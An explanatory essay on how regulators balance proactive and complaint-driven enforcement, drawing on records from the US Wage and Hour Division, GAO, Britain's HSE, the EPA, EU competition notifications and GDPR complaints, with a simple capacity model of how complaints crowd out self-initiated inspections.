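# How regulators' enforcement priorities change over time, and how to design against it

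## Proactive and complaint-driven enforcement

Regulatory enforcement means checking whether firms and people obey the rules that apply to them, and acting when they do not. Factory inspectors, bank examiners, tax auditors, competition authorities and restaurant inspectors all do this. No agency has enough staff to check everything, so each must direct its staff to some cases over others. Sometimes the agency chooses those cases itself, but often it responds to an outside event, such as a customer complaint or a crane collapse.

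The balance between proactive and complaint-driven enforcement matters because the two uncover different kinds of wrongdoing, and because the balance changes over time. Researchers have asked whether the proactive share shrinks as agencies age, leaders change, and elections approach. Lawmakers have tried various ways to protect it. The same questions now apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, since governments are still deciding who should audit them and how often.

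### How a case begins

Enforcement is proactive when the overseer starts an inspection, audit or investigation on its own initiative, as when a town's food inspector chooses to visit a restaurant that has not been inspected for a while. It is reactive when a complaint, referral, request or reported incident prompts it, as when a diner falls ill and calls the council. A statute may also require visits, such as a yearly inspection of every kitchen. The inspector makes these mandated visits whether or not anyone has complained and whether or not she thinks they are worthwhile.

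Mandated work, like proactive work, doesn't depend on a victim's complaint, but the agency's head cannot lawfully drop it when money is short or priorities change. US law, for instance, requires at least four inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine. The legal scholar Rory Van Loo shows in *Regulatory Monitors* (2019), a study of the nineteen large US federal regulators, that Congress has usually added or raised such minimums after a disaster, in industries where inspectors already had the power to visit.

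That power is unusual. Police officers generally need probable cause or a warrant to enter private premises, but an inspector from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can enter a plant without any suspicion if the visit is part of a neutral general plan. Without a power like this, an agency can hardly do proactive work inside a firm.

Agencies use different names for proactive investigations, including directed, own-initiative and *ex officio*. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) divides its inspections into "programmed" ones, which go mainly to industries and sites with high injury rates, and "unprogrammed" ones, which respond to deaths, imminent dangers, complaints and referrals. In fiscal year 2015, 46% were programmed and 54% were unprogrammed, according to *We are a small agency with a very large mission* in the trade magazine ISHN.

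Other agencies are far from an even split between proactive and complaint-driven enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US law against discrimination at work, and members of the public start most of its investigations by filing a charge. Its commissioners can also sign charges, and they signed a median of 14.5 a year between fiscal years 2015 and 2024. That is far less than 1% of the caseload, according to the EEOC's explainer *Commissioner Charges*.

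### Police patrols and fire alarms

The best-known account of why overseers rely on complaints is a 1984 article by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz. It examines how the US Congress watches the agencies to which it has delegated power, rather than how inspectors watch firms. McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished two methods, which the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still describes for legislators and their staff.

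In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency actions on its own initiative to catch and discourage violations. For example, committees question agency heads at yearly budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain of violations and seek remedies. The manual's example is from 2014, when news outlets and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while on long waiting lists for care, and Congress investigated and then passed legislation.

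McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators will prefer alarms to patrols. As Magazinnik explains in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, lecture notes from MIT, their argument assumes that members of Congress want re-election, and so want to claim credit and avoid blame. Patrols take a lot of resources, and much of the effort is spent on agency decisions that trouble no voter. An alarm comes from an aggrieved constituent who will be grateful for help, and interest groups bear the burden of monitoring. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that a Congress that seldom patrols has not neglected its duty, and that the bureaucracy is highly accountable.

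Much of this also applies to an agency that monitors firms. A complaint gives the agency an address and a named person who may go to the newspapers if nothing happens, whereas a patrol may take a week and find nothing wrong. But the alarms McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind are largely raised by organised groups with lawyers and standing to sue, while a labour inspectorate depends on whichever workers happen to know the number to ring.

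The theory also has gaps on its own terms. An alarm is useful only if someone responds to it, and Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that political scientists knew far less about when individual legislators step in than about the procedures that alert them. The response may also have little effect. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, matched congressional hearings to agencies' rates of improper payments, meaning payments that should not have been made or were for the wrong amount. Rates fell at agencies whose officials had to testify, but the average fall was about a tenth of the one-point yearly drop that the White House budget office had cited as a success.

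An alarm may also be untruthful. McCubbins returned to this problem with Lupia in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994), which models a legislator who must accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing exactly what it would do. Policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, and each player wants the outcome nearest to its own ideal point. Suppose the legislator's ideal is 0.3, the existing policy is at 0.5 and the proposal is at 0.2. The legislator should accept, since the proposal is closer to her ideal. An informed interest group whose ideal is 0.9 prefers the existing policy, so it has a motive to misdescribe the proposal. The legislator can spend resources to find out directly (a patrol) or rely on the group (an alarm), but the alarm is useful only if she knows something about the group's motives. Lupia and McCubbins were optimistic that Congress can arrange for her to have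 this knowledge. A competition authority has the same problem whenever a firm reports its rival.

### What complaints miss

Even if every complaint is honest, a regulator that relies on complaints will miss harms that nobody reports. Some kinds of harm produce few complaints, whoever the victims are.

One is harm that the victim cannot see. Victor Del Tredici, an examiner at the federal office that supervises US national banks, caught a bank president diverting loan fees into his personal account. Depositors could not have complained because they could not see the books. Van Loo recounts that Del Tredici's superiors ignored his report for nine months, and that the bank failed. Improper payments are similar. A contractor who is overpaid may know it but has little reason to say so, and the taxpayers who lose the money never learn of the transaction. Agencies find these payments by checking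 a sample of the previous year's records. The resulting estimate for fiscal year 2022, in Ban and Hill's data, was $247 billion.

Other victims can see the harm but cannot trace it to a cause. Many women took thalidomide, a sleeping pill, for morning sickness, and in Germany alone an estimated 10,000 babies were born affected by it. Parents could see that something was wrong, but connecting it to a pill taken months earlier required someone to compare many cases. The United States did not approve the drug as a sleeping pill because Frances Kelsey, about a month into her job as an examiner at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence while the manufacturer contacted the agency more than forty-six times to hurry the review. Kelsey was reviewing a drug before sale, but inspections can also catch harms that victims cannot trace, such as a chronic cough caused by smoke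 from a particular chimney.

Other victims may know how they were harmed and why, but stay quiet out of fear. An employee who suspects that she earns less than a male colleague may not want her employer to see her name on a charge. The EEOC's field offices can investigate possible age discrimination and equal pay violations without a charge, and the law firm Jackson Lewis tells employers that these investigations often start with current employees who prefer to stay anonymous.

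### The proactive share and its pitfalls

The usual summary of an agency's mix of work is the proactive share:

proactive share = self-initiated cases ÷ all cases in the same period

The share of cases an agency opens on its own initiative is easy to misread. Suppose an agency opens 1,000 cases in a year, 400 of them on its own initiative, and some years later opens 2,000, of which 500 are its own. It is doing a quarter more proactive work, but its share has fallen from 40% to 25% because its other cases rose from 600 to 1,500. A critic could present that fall as a retreat. If the agency had instead cut its own cases to 300 while the total dropped to 500, its share would have risen to 60% with less proactive work done. The share rises only when self-initiated cases grow faster or shrink more slowly than the total, so it reflects the flow of complaints as much as any decision by the agency.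 Reports of the share should also give the number of self-initiated cases and the total.

Very small shares also hide changes. EEOC commissioners signed 3 charges in fiscal year 2021 and 35 in fiscal year 2023, but their share of all charges rounded to zero in both years.

Case counts also don't reflect the size of cases. An agency that closes 90 complaints at ten hours each and runs 10 investigations of its own at 300 hours each has a proactive share of 10% by count, but about 77% by hours (3,000 of 3,900). If an agency replaces many quick spot checks with a few deep audits, it will look as though it is giving up on proactive work when it may be taking that work more seriously. Van Loo similarly observes that an agency conducting fewer examinations may be captured, meaning that it serves the interests of the firms it oversees instead of the public's, or may be examining more thoroughly.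 Staff hours would be a better measure, but few public figures are given in hours.

It is also not always clear whether a case is proactive or complaint-driven. The EEOC counts every charge that a commissioner signs as a commissioner charge, though the case may have started with an outside organisation's tip or with something staff noticed while working on an ordinary complaint. OSHA's older inspection manual classes follow-up and monitoring visits as "unprogrammed", even though the agency's own offices schedule them. So the EEOC's figures somewhat overstate how much the agency finds on its own, and OSHA's may understate how much work it schedules for itself. Comparing the two agencies' proactive shares directly would be a mistake, and even within one agency a change of definition can look like a change of behaviour.

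The proactive share of cases also depends on how a study counts mandated work. If an agency has 400 self-initiated cases, 400 reactive ones and 200 that a statute requires, the proactive share is 40% when the mandated cases count only toward the total, 50% when they are excluded, and 60% when they count as proactive because no complaint prompted them. None of these methods is wrong, but a study has to use one throughout.

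The pool of workplaces an agency can choose to inspect can change too. Employers that join OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise firms with good safety systems, are exempt from programmed inspections, according to OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*. As more employers join, OSHA has fewer workplaces to select for these inspections, however many it wants to carry out.

A rise in recorded violations does not necessarily mean that more violations occurred. Ban and Hill found that estimates of improper payments rose in the year of a hearing and then fell. Their reading of the transcripts suggests that officials had started looking harder.

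### Which clock is running

Claims that enforcement weakens "with tenure" can refer to at least four different clocks.

If an agency's age itself affects enforcement, the effect should appear as a gradual trend over decades. The term "enforcement drift" fits this kind of trend, a lasting change in what a regulator enforces, or in how it finds cases, without any change in the law. A leader's time in office restarts with each appointment, so an effect of leadership should appear as a jump near the date a new leader takes over, possibly followed by a slow slide. The time an inspector has dealt with the same firm varies across firms within an agency and returns to zero when the agency rotates its staff. If a regulator goes easy on firms before each election and returns to normal afterwards, its enforcement follows an electoral cycle, and its long-run average may not change.

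A drop in enforcement caused by new political leadership can be mistaken for an effect of an agency's age. In 1981 President Reagan appointed Ann Gorsuch to run the EPA, and she immediately suspended hazardous-waste rules and cut the agency's legal cases by 84%. She resigned within two years amid public anger. The EPA was about eleven years old when she took over, so a chart of its cases by age would show a collapse in its second decade, and a reader who didn't know about Gorsuch might blame ageing. Proactive work is probably more vulnerable to changes in leadership than litigation is because, as Van Loo notes, lawsuits are public by default and inspection reports often are not.

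The EEOC's recent figures suggest the opposite. The agency was nearly sixty years old when its commissioner charges jumped to 35 in a year. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Commissioner Charge Hike Puts More Power in Members' Hands* (2024) attributed the rise to individual commissioners pursuing issues that concerned them, even when their party was in the minority. Some of the jump is a rebound from the pandemic, when the count fell to 3 a year, but the rebound can't explain all of it, because 35 is twice the highest count of the previous five years.

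Within one agency, age and calendar year advance together, so researchers cannot use data from that agency alone to separate the effects of aging from those of a deregulatory period. They need to compare agencies with different founding dates. The effect of an inspector's time in the job is easier to isolate, because two firms in the same town and year may have inspectors with very different lengths of service. The effects of leadership and elections are the hardest to separate in the United States, where a new president usually brings new agency heads within months. The useful cases are leaders who arrive in the middle of a presidential term or serve fixed terms that outlast one.

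## What the records show over time

Few overseers publish yearly figures on how many of their cases they chose themselves. Four have records long enough to show a trend: the US agency that enforces the minimum wage, the auditor that works for the US Congress, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, and the EPA. One of them almost doubled its proactive work within a decade, while another gave up nearly all of it.

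### The Wage and Hour Division

The Wage and Hour Division of the US Department of Labor enforces the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which sets the federal minimum wage and overtime pay. The act covers more than 143 million workers at over 9.8 million workplaces, and in fiscal year 2019 the division had 780 investigators, or one for about every 12,600 workplaces.

The division calls its proactive cases "directed". The rest are "complaint-based", which begin when a worker, or someone else with good reason to suspect a violation, complains. The figures come from *Fair Labor Standards Act* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO counted the cases that the division closed each year after deciding whether the employer had complied. The count includes full investigations and conciliations, in which staff settle a small problem,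 such as one worker's missed pay cheque, over the phone.

Directed cases made up about a fifth of all cases in fiscal years 2010 and 2011 and about a third from 2012 to 2019 (36% in 2019). Between 2010 and 2019, the number of directed cases almost doubled, from roughly 4,600 to 8,900, while complaint cases fell from roughly 18,300 to 15,800. The total rose slightly, from about 22,900 to 24,700, so a shrinking total cannot explain the larger directed share. Phone settlements cannot explain it either, since they made up about half of complaint cases in both years. Because of these settlements, though, directed cases probably took up a larger share of staff time than of the caseload.

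Meanwhile, the division lost a quarter of its investigators between 2010, when it had 1,035, and 2019. Officials told GAO that flat appropriations had led to a hiring freeze, and after inflation the budget shrank by 13.8%. Even so, the division deliberately kept up the work that nobody was asking for.

In 2010 the division commissioned a study from the economist David Weil, who later ran the division. Weil's *Improving Workplace Conditions Through Strategic Enforcement* introduced what the division calls strategic enforcement. The approach starts from the premise that complaints are a poor guide to where employers break the law, because the most underpaid workers are often the least likely to complain. The division therefore set out to find industries with many violations and few complaints, and to send investigators there without waiting for a complaint.

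The division used the Current Population Survey, a large government survey that asks households about hours and pay, to estimate how many workers in each industry earned less than the law required and how much each was owed. It used its own database to calculate each industry's complaint rate, which is the number of complaints divided by the number of workers the act covers. Suppose two industries each employ 100,000 people and underpay 10,000 of them, but one produces 500 complaints a year and the other 50. A division that follows complaints will open ten times as many cases in the first. Under strategic enforcement, it makes up the difference by opening cases in the second without waiting for complaints.

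In 2011 this exercise produced a list of 20 priority industries, including food services, hotels, landscaping and janitorial work. The national office then set targets for its regional offices and checked them. Between fiscal years 2014 and 2019 the priority industries' share of all cases rose from 75% to 80%.

The targets may matter as much as the list of priority industries. The Wage and Hour Division already had a list of nine low-wage industries in the early 2000s, but its cases in those industries fell by 11.5% between fiscal years 2001 and 2004, according to its *2004 Statistics Fact Sheet*. Complaints rose by 9% over the same years, while enforcement hours stayed at about a million. The fact sheet gives the number of self-initiated cases only for child labour, where they rose from 2,021 to 2,155, so it does not show whether the one-in-five share of 2010 was normal for the division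 or a low point.

According to GAO's summary, Weil's study also suggests that a directed investigation can deter more than a complaint case if the division publicises the result, because other employers in the industry then have a reason to check their own payrolls. The Department of Labor has reported that directed investigations find violations as effectively as complaint cases, which is a little surprising because a complaint comes with a specific allegation. This is the department's assessment of its own strategy, but if it is even nearly right, the division gave up little by choosing its own targets.

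The division did give up some complaints. Officials in all five district offices that GAO interviewed said they rarely worked on low-priority complaints, meaning legitimate ones from outside the priority industries with no urgent issue such as a dismissal or child labour. Some told those workers that they could sue their employer. Between 2014 and 2019 the division closed about 20% of complaints without any action, for this and other reasons, such as lack of jurisdiction. The figure ranged from 4% to 46% across district offices. GAO could not tell whether the offices were applying the same standard, because the division's database had no field for why a complaint was closed without action.

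GAO's series ends in fiscal year 2019. Congress raised the division's budget to $242 million the next year, but by September 2020 the division had 787 investigators, hardly more than before.

### The Government Accountability Office

GAO's own work has moved in the opposite direction. Congress created the office in 1921 to monitor the executive branch's spending, and gave its head, the Comptroller General, a single fifteen-year term. GAO (2014) lists three sources for its reports: requests from committees and members of Congress, mandates in laws and committee reports, and the Comptroller General's own authority to start an audit. Only audits started under that authority are proactive.

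The U.S. Code requires GAO to tell Congress how many staff hours it spent on each of the three over the previous three years. But the figures that span decades come from speeches and testimony, and they do not all measure the same thing.

David Walker, who became Comptroller General in 1998, gave the widest comparison in testimony published in the House Committee on Government Reform's *The U.S. General Accounting Office* (2001). *The Evolution of the General Accounting Office* (Havens, 1990), a history by a senior GAO official, fills some of the gaps. Congress now mandates or requests about 95% of GAO's work, according to GAO (2025).

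| Year | Self-initiated share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 90% | "work" |
| 1969 | at least 90% | reports |
| 1977 | 65% | staff resources |
| 1981 | 65% | "work" |
| 1988 | 0% to 20%, depending on the subject | staff resources |
| 1999 | 5% | "work" |
| 2025 | about 5% | "work" |

The self-initiated share of GAO's work fell by 25 points between 1966 and 1981, but much of that fall came from growth in the total, as GAO's staff grew from just over 4,000 to just over 5,000. If staff time followed the same proportions, the number of people working on self-initiated audits fell by only a tenth, from about 3,600 to about 3,250, and Congress was mostly adding new work to what GAO already did.

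Self-initiated work then collapsed quickly. By 1988 requests were taking up between 80% and 100% of GAO's resources. Walker told the House committee that rising requests and a shrinking agency had together squeezed out the office's own projects: "what gives is the self-initiated work". GAO did lose about 40% of its staff in the 1990s, but nearly all of the fall in self-initiated work took place in the 1980s, when Havens records a steady staff of 5,000 to 5,100. The staff cuts therefore can't be the main cause of the fall, though they can explain why self-initiated work never recovered.

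The remaining factor is demand from Congress. The 1921 act required GAO to carry out investigations that Congress ordered, but for half a century committees ordered few. Members who lost trust in what the executive branch told them during the Vietnam War, Watergate and the 1973 oil shortage turned to GAO instead. Laws of 1970 and 1974 gave GAO a formal role in evaluating government programmes. GAO had already become less keen to initiate audits of defence contractors after congressmen attacked those audits at hearings in 1965. GAO officials testified 24 times in 1969, 111 times in fiscal year 1977 and well over 200 times in 1988. By 2000 the office was receiving 40 to 50 requests a week.

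In *The General Accounting Office* (1994), Walker's predecessor, Bowsher, testified that the law requires GAO to take up requests from committee chairs, and that GAO gives the senior members of the minority party equal priority as a matter of policy. Walker said that requests from members outside the relevant committee came last, and that GAO might soon have to stop taking requests from individual members. GAO worked on its own ideas in whatever time was left over.

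Whether this is a loss depends partly on what an auditor is for. Havens describes it as a success, in which GAO made itself useful to legislators and they asked for more. Walker also called the growth in requests good, but he worried about problems that no committee had yet noticed. He thought it unreasonable to expect Congress to spot every issue in time, and wanted some freedom to examine slow-moving ones, such as the effects of an ageing population, before they became crises. He had renamed self-initiated work "research and development" because some people disliked the old name.

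The 5% figure probably understates GAO's freedom to choose what it studies. Its staff talk constantly with committees about what to study, and Bowsher described plans, made after consulting Congress, for individual audits two to three years ahead. Some of the later requests must be for audits GAO already wanted to do.

Within that 95%, a growing share of the work comes from mandates in law rather than committee requests. Mandates made up none of GAO's work in 1966, about 2% in 1981 and 23% in 1999, and they now account for about half. A committee can drop a request it has lost interest in, but a mandate stands until it expires or Congress repeals it. Lips (2026), a witness statement to a House committee, counts 113 new mandates in fiscal year 2025 and proposes that GAO list those whose removal would free it for audits likely to save more money. Waiting for demand to ease looks less promising.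 GAO's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* reports an average of 627 new requests and mandates a year over the previous four years. Its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* reports 538 for that year, when Congress's share of the work was still 95%.

### Britain's Health and Safety Executive

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has regulated workplace safety in Britain since the mid-1970s. Its record of inspection counts is the longest of the four, with a gap in the middle.

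Hansard (1996), the official record of parliamentary debates, contains ten years of HSE inspection figures given by a minister. HSE carried out 164,098 inspections in 1986–87, 175,070 at the peak in 1991–92, and 124,869 in 1995–96. These figures include planned preventive inspections and visits to check nuclear site licences, but not reactive work such as accident investigations.

The number of HSE inspections kept falling, from 116,652 in 1996–97 to 75,237 in 2001–02. The minister who gave those numbers in Hansard (2002) blamed reactive work, which had grown in both quantity and complexity. Investigations had risen from 27,889 to 37,855. If inspections and investigations are the whole caseload, the proactive share fell from 81% to 67% in five years. But HSE did about 41,400 fewer inspections and only about 10,000 more investigations, so for investigations to explain the whole drop, each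 extra one would have had to take as much time as four inspections. That is possible, since an inquiry into a death can take months. It is also a convenient explanation for a minister to give, and the figures alone can't confirm it because they don't include, for instance, how many inspectors HSE had in those years.

HSE states that from 2003–04 it stopped publishing its number of inspections and instead reported how efficiently it allocated front-line staff to its priorities. According to HSE's *Staff days committed to inspection activity*, its main field directorate had an internal target in the mid-2000s of a 60:40 ratio of proactive to reactive time. Proactive time included advice and work on standards as well as inspection.

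In the best-known cut, the government announced in March 2011 that proactive inspections would fall by a third, or about 11,000 a year, according to Safety and Health Practitioner's *Government wields axe over safety inspections* (2011). Inspectors would stop making proactive visits to farms, quarries, and health and social care, although the government accepted that these sectors were still comparatively high-risk. Money was one reason, and Safety and Health Practitioner's *Inspection-retreat plans disclosed in leaked letter* connected the plan to a 35% cut in HSE's government funding. The Hampton Review, a 2005 study of British regulators, had already proposed that no inspection should take place without a reason and that inspections by all regulators should fall by a third, according to a briefing by the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy.

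It is unclear whether HSE's inspections fell by a third, because the starting point is harder to check than the end point. A cut of 11,000 that amounts to a third implies a fall from about 33,000 inspections to about 22,000. The construction union UCATT, in *Union hits out at Govt's decision to cut proactive safety inspections*, called 22,000 an effective cap and complained that the government had set it without an impact assessment. That end point fits the later records, which show about 21,700 inspections in 2011–12 and no more than 23,470 in any of the next six years. For 2009–10 and 2010–11, a ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, gives no number because HSE had not collated any. Slides from the TUC, the British trade union federation, put the field directorate's inspections at 23,000 in 2008–09 for 884,000 premises,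 or one visit to each every 38 years. The 2011–12 total was 34% below 33,000 but only about 6% below 23,000, though the latter figure leaves out HSE's other directorates.

The cut spared reactive work. HSE wrote that its response to incidents and complaints "has and will remain unchanged", and in 2011–12 it followed up more than 10,400 complaints and investigated almost 4,000 incidents. If each complaint and incident is counted as one case, proactive work made up about 60% of the total that year.

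Local councils, which inspect many lower-risk workplaces such as shops and offices, cut inspections much further under the same policy. According to an HSE progress report quoted by the TUC, their inspections fell from 70,700 in 2011–12 to 6,400 in 2012–13, a projection from mid-year returns. Even if that projection was far too low, councils cut several times as many visits as HSE did. Their inspections of premises in the highest risk category fell by 44%, and one council in five admitted to doing no proactive inspections.

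HSE's own proactive inspections continued to decline without a new announcement on the scale of 2011. British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year* reports 16,800 in 2022–23, a hundred more than the year before. For 2025–26, HSE (2026) reports 14,927 against a target of 14,000. That is a further 31% below the 2011–12 figure.

| Year | Proactive inspections by HSE |
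|---|---|
| 1986–87 | 164,098 |
| 1991–92 | 175,070 |
| 1996–97 | 116,652 |
| 2001–02 | 75,237 |
| 2003–04 to 2010–11 | no published total |
| 2011–12 | about 21,700 |
| 2017–18 | about 20,000 |
| 2022–23 | 16,800 |
| 2025–26 | 14,927 |

The figures up to 1995–96 include nuclear site visits, while the latest one excludes planned inspections of major hazards such as chemical plants and offshore installations, which HSE counts separately. The 91% fall from peak to present therefore overstates the change, though the true fall is probably still large.

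The table shows that the widely debated 2011 cut came near the end of the decline in inspections. It removed about 11,000 inspections a year. The annual total had already fallen by about 100,000 in the decade before 2002, under both Conservative and Labour governments, and must have fallen by another 40,000 or so during the years when HSE published no total.

The latest figures also show HSE responding to the inspection target it now promises to meet. It was behind schedule at the end of December 2025, after carrying out 3,018 inspections in three months against a planned 3,939. In the next three months it carried out 5,311, more than a third of the year's total, and finished the year 7% over target.

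### The Environmental Protection Agency

The EPA's inspections have fallen too, though much less steeply. Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the numbers in *What Happened to EPA Enforcement?* on Legal Planet, drawing on a report by the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group. The agency carried out about 11,000 inspections in 2013 and about 9,500 in President Obama's final year. The number was about 8,200 under President Trump before the pandemic and much lower in the two worst pandemic years. It recovered to 8,500 in 2024, 23% below 2013.

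These counts include all inspections and don't separate the visits the EPA planned from those that followed a tip or a spill, so they show how much the agency inspected but not how it chose where to go.

Staff numbers moved in the same direction. The EPA's enforcement office had about 3,200 people before the 2008 financial crisis, about 2,400 in Trump's first term and about 2,700 under Biden. In a 2021 report covering 2007 to 2018, the EPA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, named the loss of resources as a primary cause of the decline in enforcement. The inspector general also blamed the agency's leaders for deciding to concentrate on the most serious cases and, from 2017, to defer more to state regulators and put more weight on helping firms comply.

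The president's party explains less of the decline in enforcement than one might expect. Inspections fell by about 1,500 between 2013 and the end of Obama's presidency, and by about 1,300 from then until the pandemic. Court cases fell earlier and further. The EPA sent 327 civil cases to the Justice Department in Obama's first year, 81 in his last, and 60 by the time Biden left office.

Farber infers from the gap between inspections and lawsuits that many inspections end in informal fixes that no statistic records. He adds that the decline may not be a simple collapse, because the EPA may have become better at picking the worst violators, and states and citizen groups enforce the same laws. Air pollution has kept falling over the same period. None of this shows that the lost inspections were worthless, because manufacturing also moved abroad and gas replaced coal during that time. Nobody knows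 how much cleaner the air would have been with 2,500 more inspections a year. Early in Trump's second term, Farber expected enforcement to fall to record lows, as the president was promoting a 60% cut to the agency's budget.

### Age, budgets and decisions

Proactive work does not inevitably decline as an agency ages. The Wage and Hour Division's proactive share jumped when the law it enforces was more than seventy years old. GAO's record partly fits a decline with age, but it still chose nine-tenths of its own work at 45, and most of the decline came within a single decade. HSE's inspections were still rising in its mid-teens and have fallen for most of the time since.

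Budgets have a clearer effect, but they don't determine the outcome. The Wage and Hour Division lost 25% of its investigators between 2010 and 2019 but almost doubled its self-initiated cases. The EPA's enforcement staff also shrank by 25% between the mid-2000s and Trump's first term, and the agency cut its inspections by about a quarter. GAO lost most of its self-initiated work in a decade when it lost almost no staff.

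The closest comparison is between the Wage and Hour Division and HSE, because both made their choice in 2011 with less money in real terms. HSE promised to keep responding to complaints and incidents as before, so all of its savings came from proactive inspections. The division protected its directed cases and let some complaints go unanswered. In both cases, the people at the top decided which work to cut. Those people are not always the agency's own head. At HSE they were ministers, and at GAO they were committee chairs.

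The records support this to different extents, depending on what each one counts. The Wage and Hour Division's record gives both the directed share and the total, but the series GAO published covers only ten years. GAO's own figures give a share without a matching number of audits, and the unit changes from reports to staff time to "work", so the amount of self-initiated work can only be estimated. HSE's records give the number of proactive inspections, but include a comparable count of reactive work for only a few years, among them 1996–97, 2001–02 and 2011–12. The EPA's records give only a total, so they can't show whether its proactive share has risen or fallen since 2013.

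## How complaints displace self-initiated work

British ministers announced their 2011 cut to proactive inspections, but an agency can also lose its proactive work without anyone deciding to cut it. Staff have to answer complaints as they arrive, and proactive inspections get whatever time is left. A short formula shows how quickly that time can run out.

### The capacity model

Suppose an agency has H staff hours in a year. It receives C complaints, which take c hours each. Mandated work takes M hours, and each proactive inspection takes s hours. If staff deal with complaints and mandated work first, then

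proactive inspections = (H − C×c − M) ÷ s

A hypothetical agency has 150,000 staff hours a year and no mandated work. It receives 6,000 complaints a year and spends 15 hours on each, or 90,000 hours in total. The other 60,000 hours are enough for 1,500 inspections of 40 hours each. If complaints rise by 30%, they take 117,000 hours and leave time for 825 inspections. If the agency then loses 10% of its staff hours, it can carry out only 450.

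| | Staff hours | Hours on complaints | Hours left | Proactive inspections | Proactive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 150,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 | 1,500 | 20% |
| 30% more complaints | 150,000 | 117,000 | 33,000 | 825 | 10% |
| 10% fewer staff hours as well | 135,000 | 117,000 | 18,000 | 450 | 5% |

Neither change is extreme, but together they remove 70% of the inspections. The staff cut removes 15,000 hours, which would have been a quarter of the agency's inspection time at the starting point but is nearly half after the rise in complaints. An agency that has already lost much of its proactive work is therefore the most vulnerable to further budget cuts.

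New mandates also displace proactive inspections. If the legislature requires 10,000 hours of fixed visits and provides no extra staff, the agency can do only 200 inspections instead of 450. If complaints reach 9,000 a year, they take up all 135,000 hours even without a mandate. The agency then does no proactive work, and any further complaints join a backlog.

The formula puts proactive inspections last because agencies usually have good reason to do them last. A complainant who gets no answer can call again, write to her representative or sue. A mandated inspection has a due date that an auditor can check, though agencies miss those dates too, as overdue nursing-home inspections show. Nobody is waiting for a proactive inspection, so a manager can put it off month after month. The firm that escapes it will not protest, and the workers or customers it would have protected rarely know it was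 planned.

But the agency has some control over the terms in the formula. The Wage and Hour Division protected its directed cases partly by leaving low-priority complaints alone and partly by moving work between offices. Its regional officials told GAO that they might give extra directed investigations to a district office with few complaints. Without such transfers, offices with many complaints would do no proactive work even while other offices had time to spare.

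The formula also assumes that the number of complaints doesn't depend on the number of inspections, which may be too optimistic. If firms break the law more often once inspectors stop visiting, some victims will complain, and handling those complaints will leave even less time for inspections.

### Notifications in EU competition law

For four decades the European Commission received work that it could not refuse, most of it from the firms it regulated.

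The treaty that founded the European Economic Community banned agreements between firms that restrict competition, but allowed exemptions under certain conditions. Under Regulation 17 of 1962, only the Commission could grant an exemption, and a firm had to notify the Commission of its agreement to get one. A manufacturer that gave one dealer the sole right to sell its products in France might do this, for example. A banned agreement was void without an exemption, and the Commission could not backdate an exemption to before the firm had notified it, so cautious firms notified whatever they could. By 1967, four years after the system began, 37,450 cases had piled up, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999).

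The Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, predicted this in 1961, when it warned that the proposed system could overload the Commission with administrative work and keep it from examining agreements and their effects in depth.

The Commission spent the next three decades trying to reduce the number of notifications and the time each one took. From 1970 it published notices telling firms that agreements of minor importance fell outside the ban. It exempted whole categories of agreement, such as franchises, so firms did not need to notify them. It also began sending "comfort letters", in which a senior official told a firm informally that its agreement looked acceptable. A formal exemption required the Commission to publish notices, eventually in eleven languages, and to consult a committee of member states, whereas a comfort letter usually required neither. By the late 1990s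 the Commission was closing more than 90% of notifications without a formal decision.

These measures kept the system running but did not free much time for investigations. Between 1988 and 1998, 58% of the Commission's new cases were notifications, 29% were complaints, and 13% were cases it opened on its own initiative.

The notifications were also a poor source of information about serious offences. Firms that secretly fix prices don't ask the competition authority for permission, and the white paper acknowledges that firms almost never notified the most harmful agreements. Some firms notified agreements to stall national cases against them, because once the Commission opened proceedings, national competition authorities lost jurisdiction and national courts could suspend their cases.

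The Commission wrote the white paper to argue for a reform it wanted, and the paper's figures do not quite prove displacement. Firms could notify from the start, so there is no earlier period without notifications to compare with the 13%. Counting cases also understates the work that goes into investigations, since a cartel inquiry takes far longer than a comfort letter. Still, the Commission tried nearly every way of processing notifications faster before it concluded that it had to stop taking them.

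Regulation 1/2003 abolished notification from 1 May 2004. As Mondaq's *Regulation 1/2003 from burdensome regulation to self assessment* describes, firms now judge for themselves whether their agreements are lawful, and the authorities can challenge them afterwards. This removes most of C in the formula, which automatically raises the proactive share. If the Commission had received no notifications between 1988 and 1998 and done nothing else differently, own-initiative cases would have made up 31% of its total instead of 13%. A higher share after 2004 is therefore weak evidence that the Commission used the time it saved to look for cartels.

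### Complaints under the GDPR

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, anyone can complain free of charge to a national data protection authority about how an organisation has used their personal data. The authority must handle every complaint, and complainants can take it to court if it does not. Authorities are also supposed to investigate on their own initiative, but the GDPR sets no minimum number of these investigations.

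Data protection authorities collectively receive over 100,000 complaints a year and have launched over 20,000 own-initiative investigations, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). If those investigations span May 2018 to the end of 2023, they average roughly 3,600 a year, or one for every 27 complaints.

Staff at the authorities report the same displacement that the formula shows. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 of them, from all 27 member states, in 2022 and 2023 for *GDPR in practice* (2024). Many said their authority put complaints first, and interviewees in several countries said this meant it could open fewer investigations on its own initiative. One said complaints had risen by 80% in two years. Two authorities could investigate only in the capital city because travel cost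 too much.

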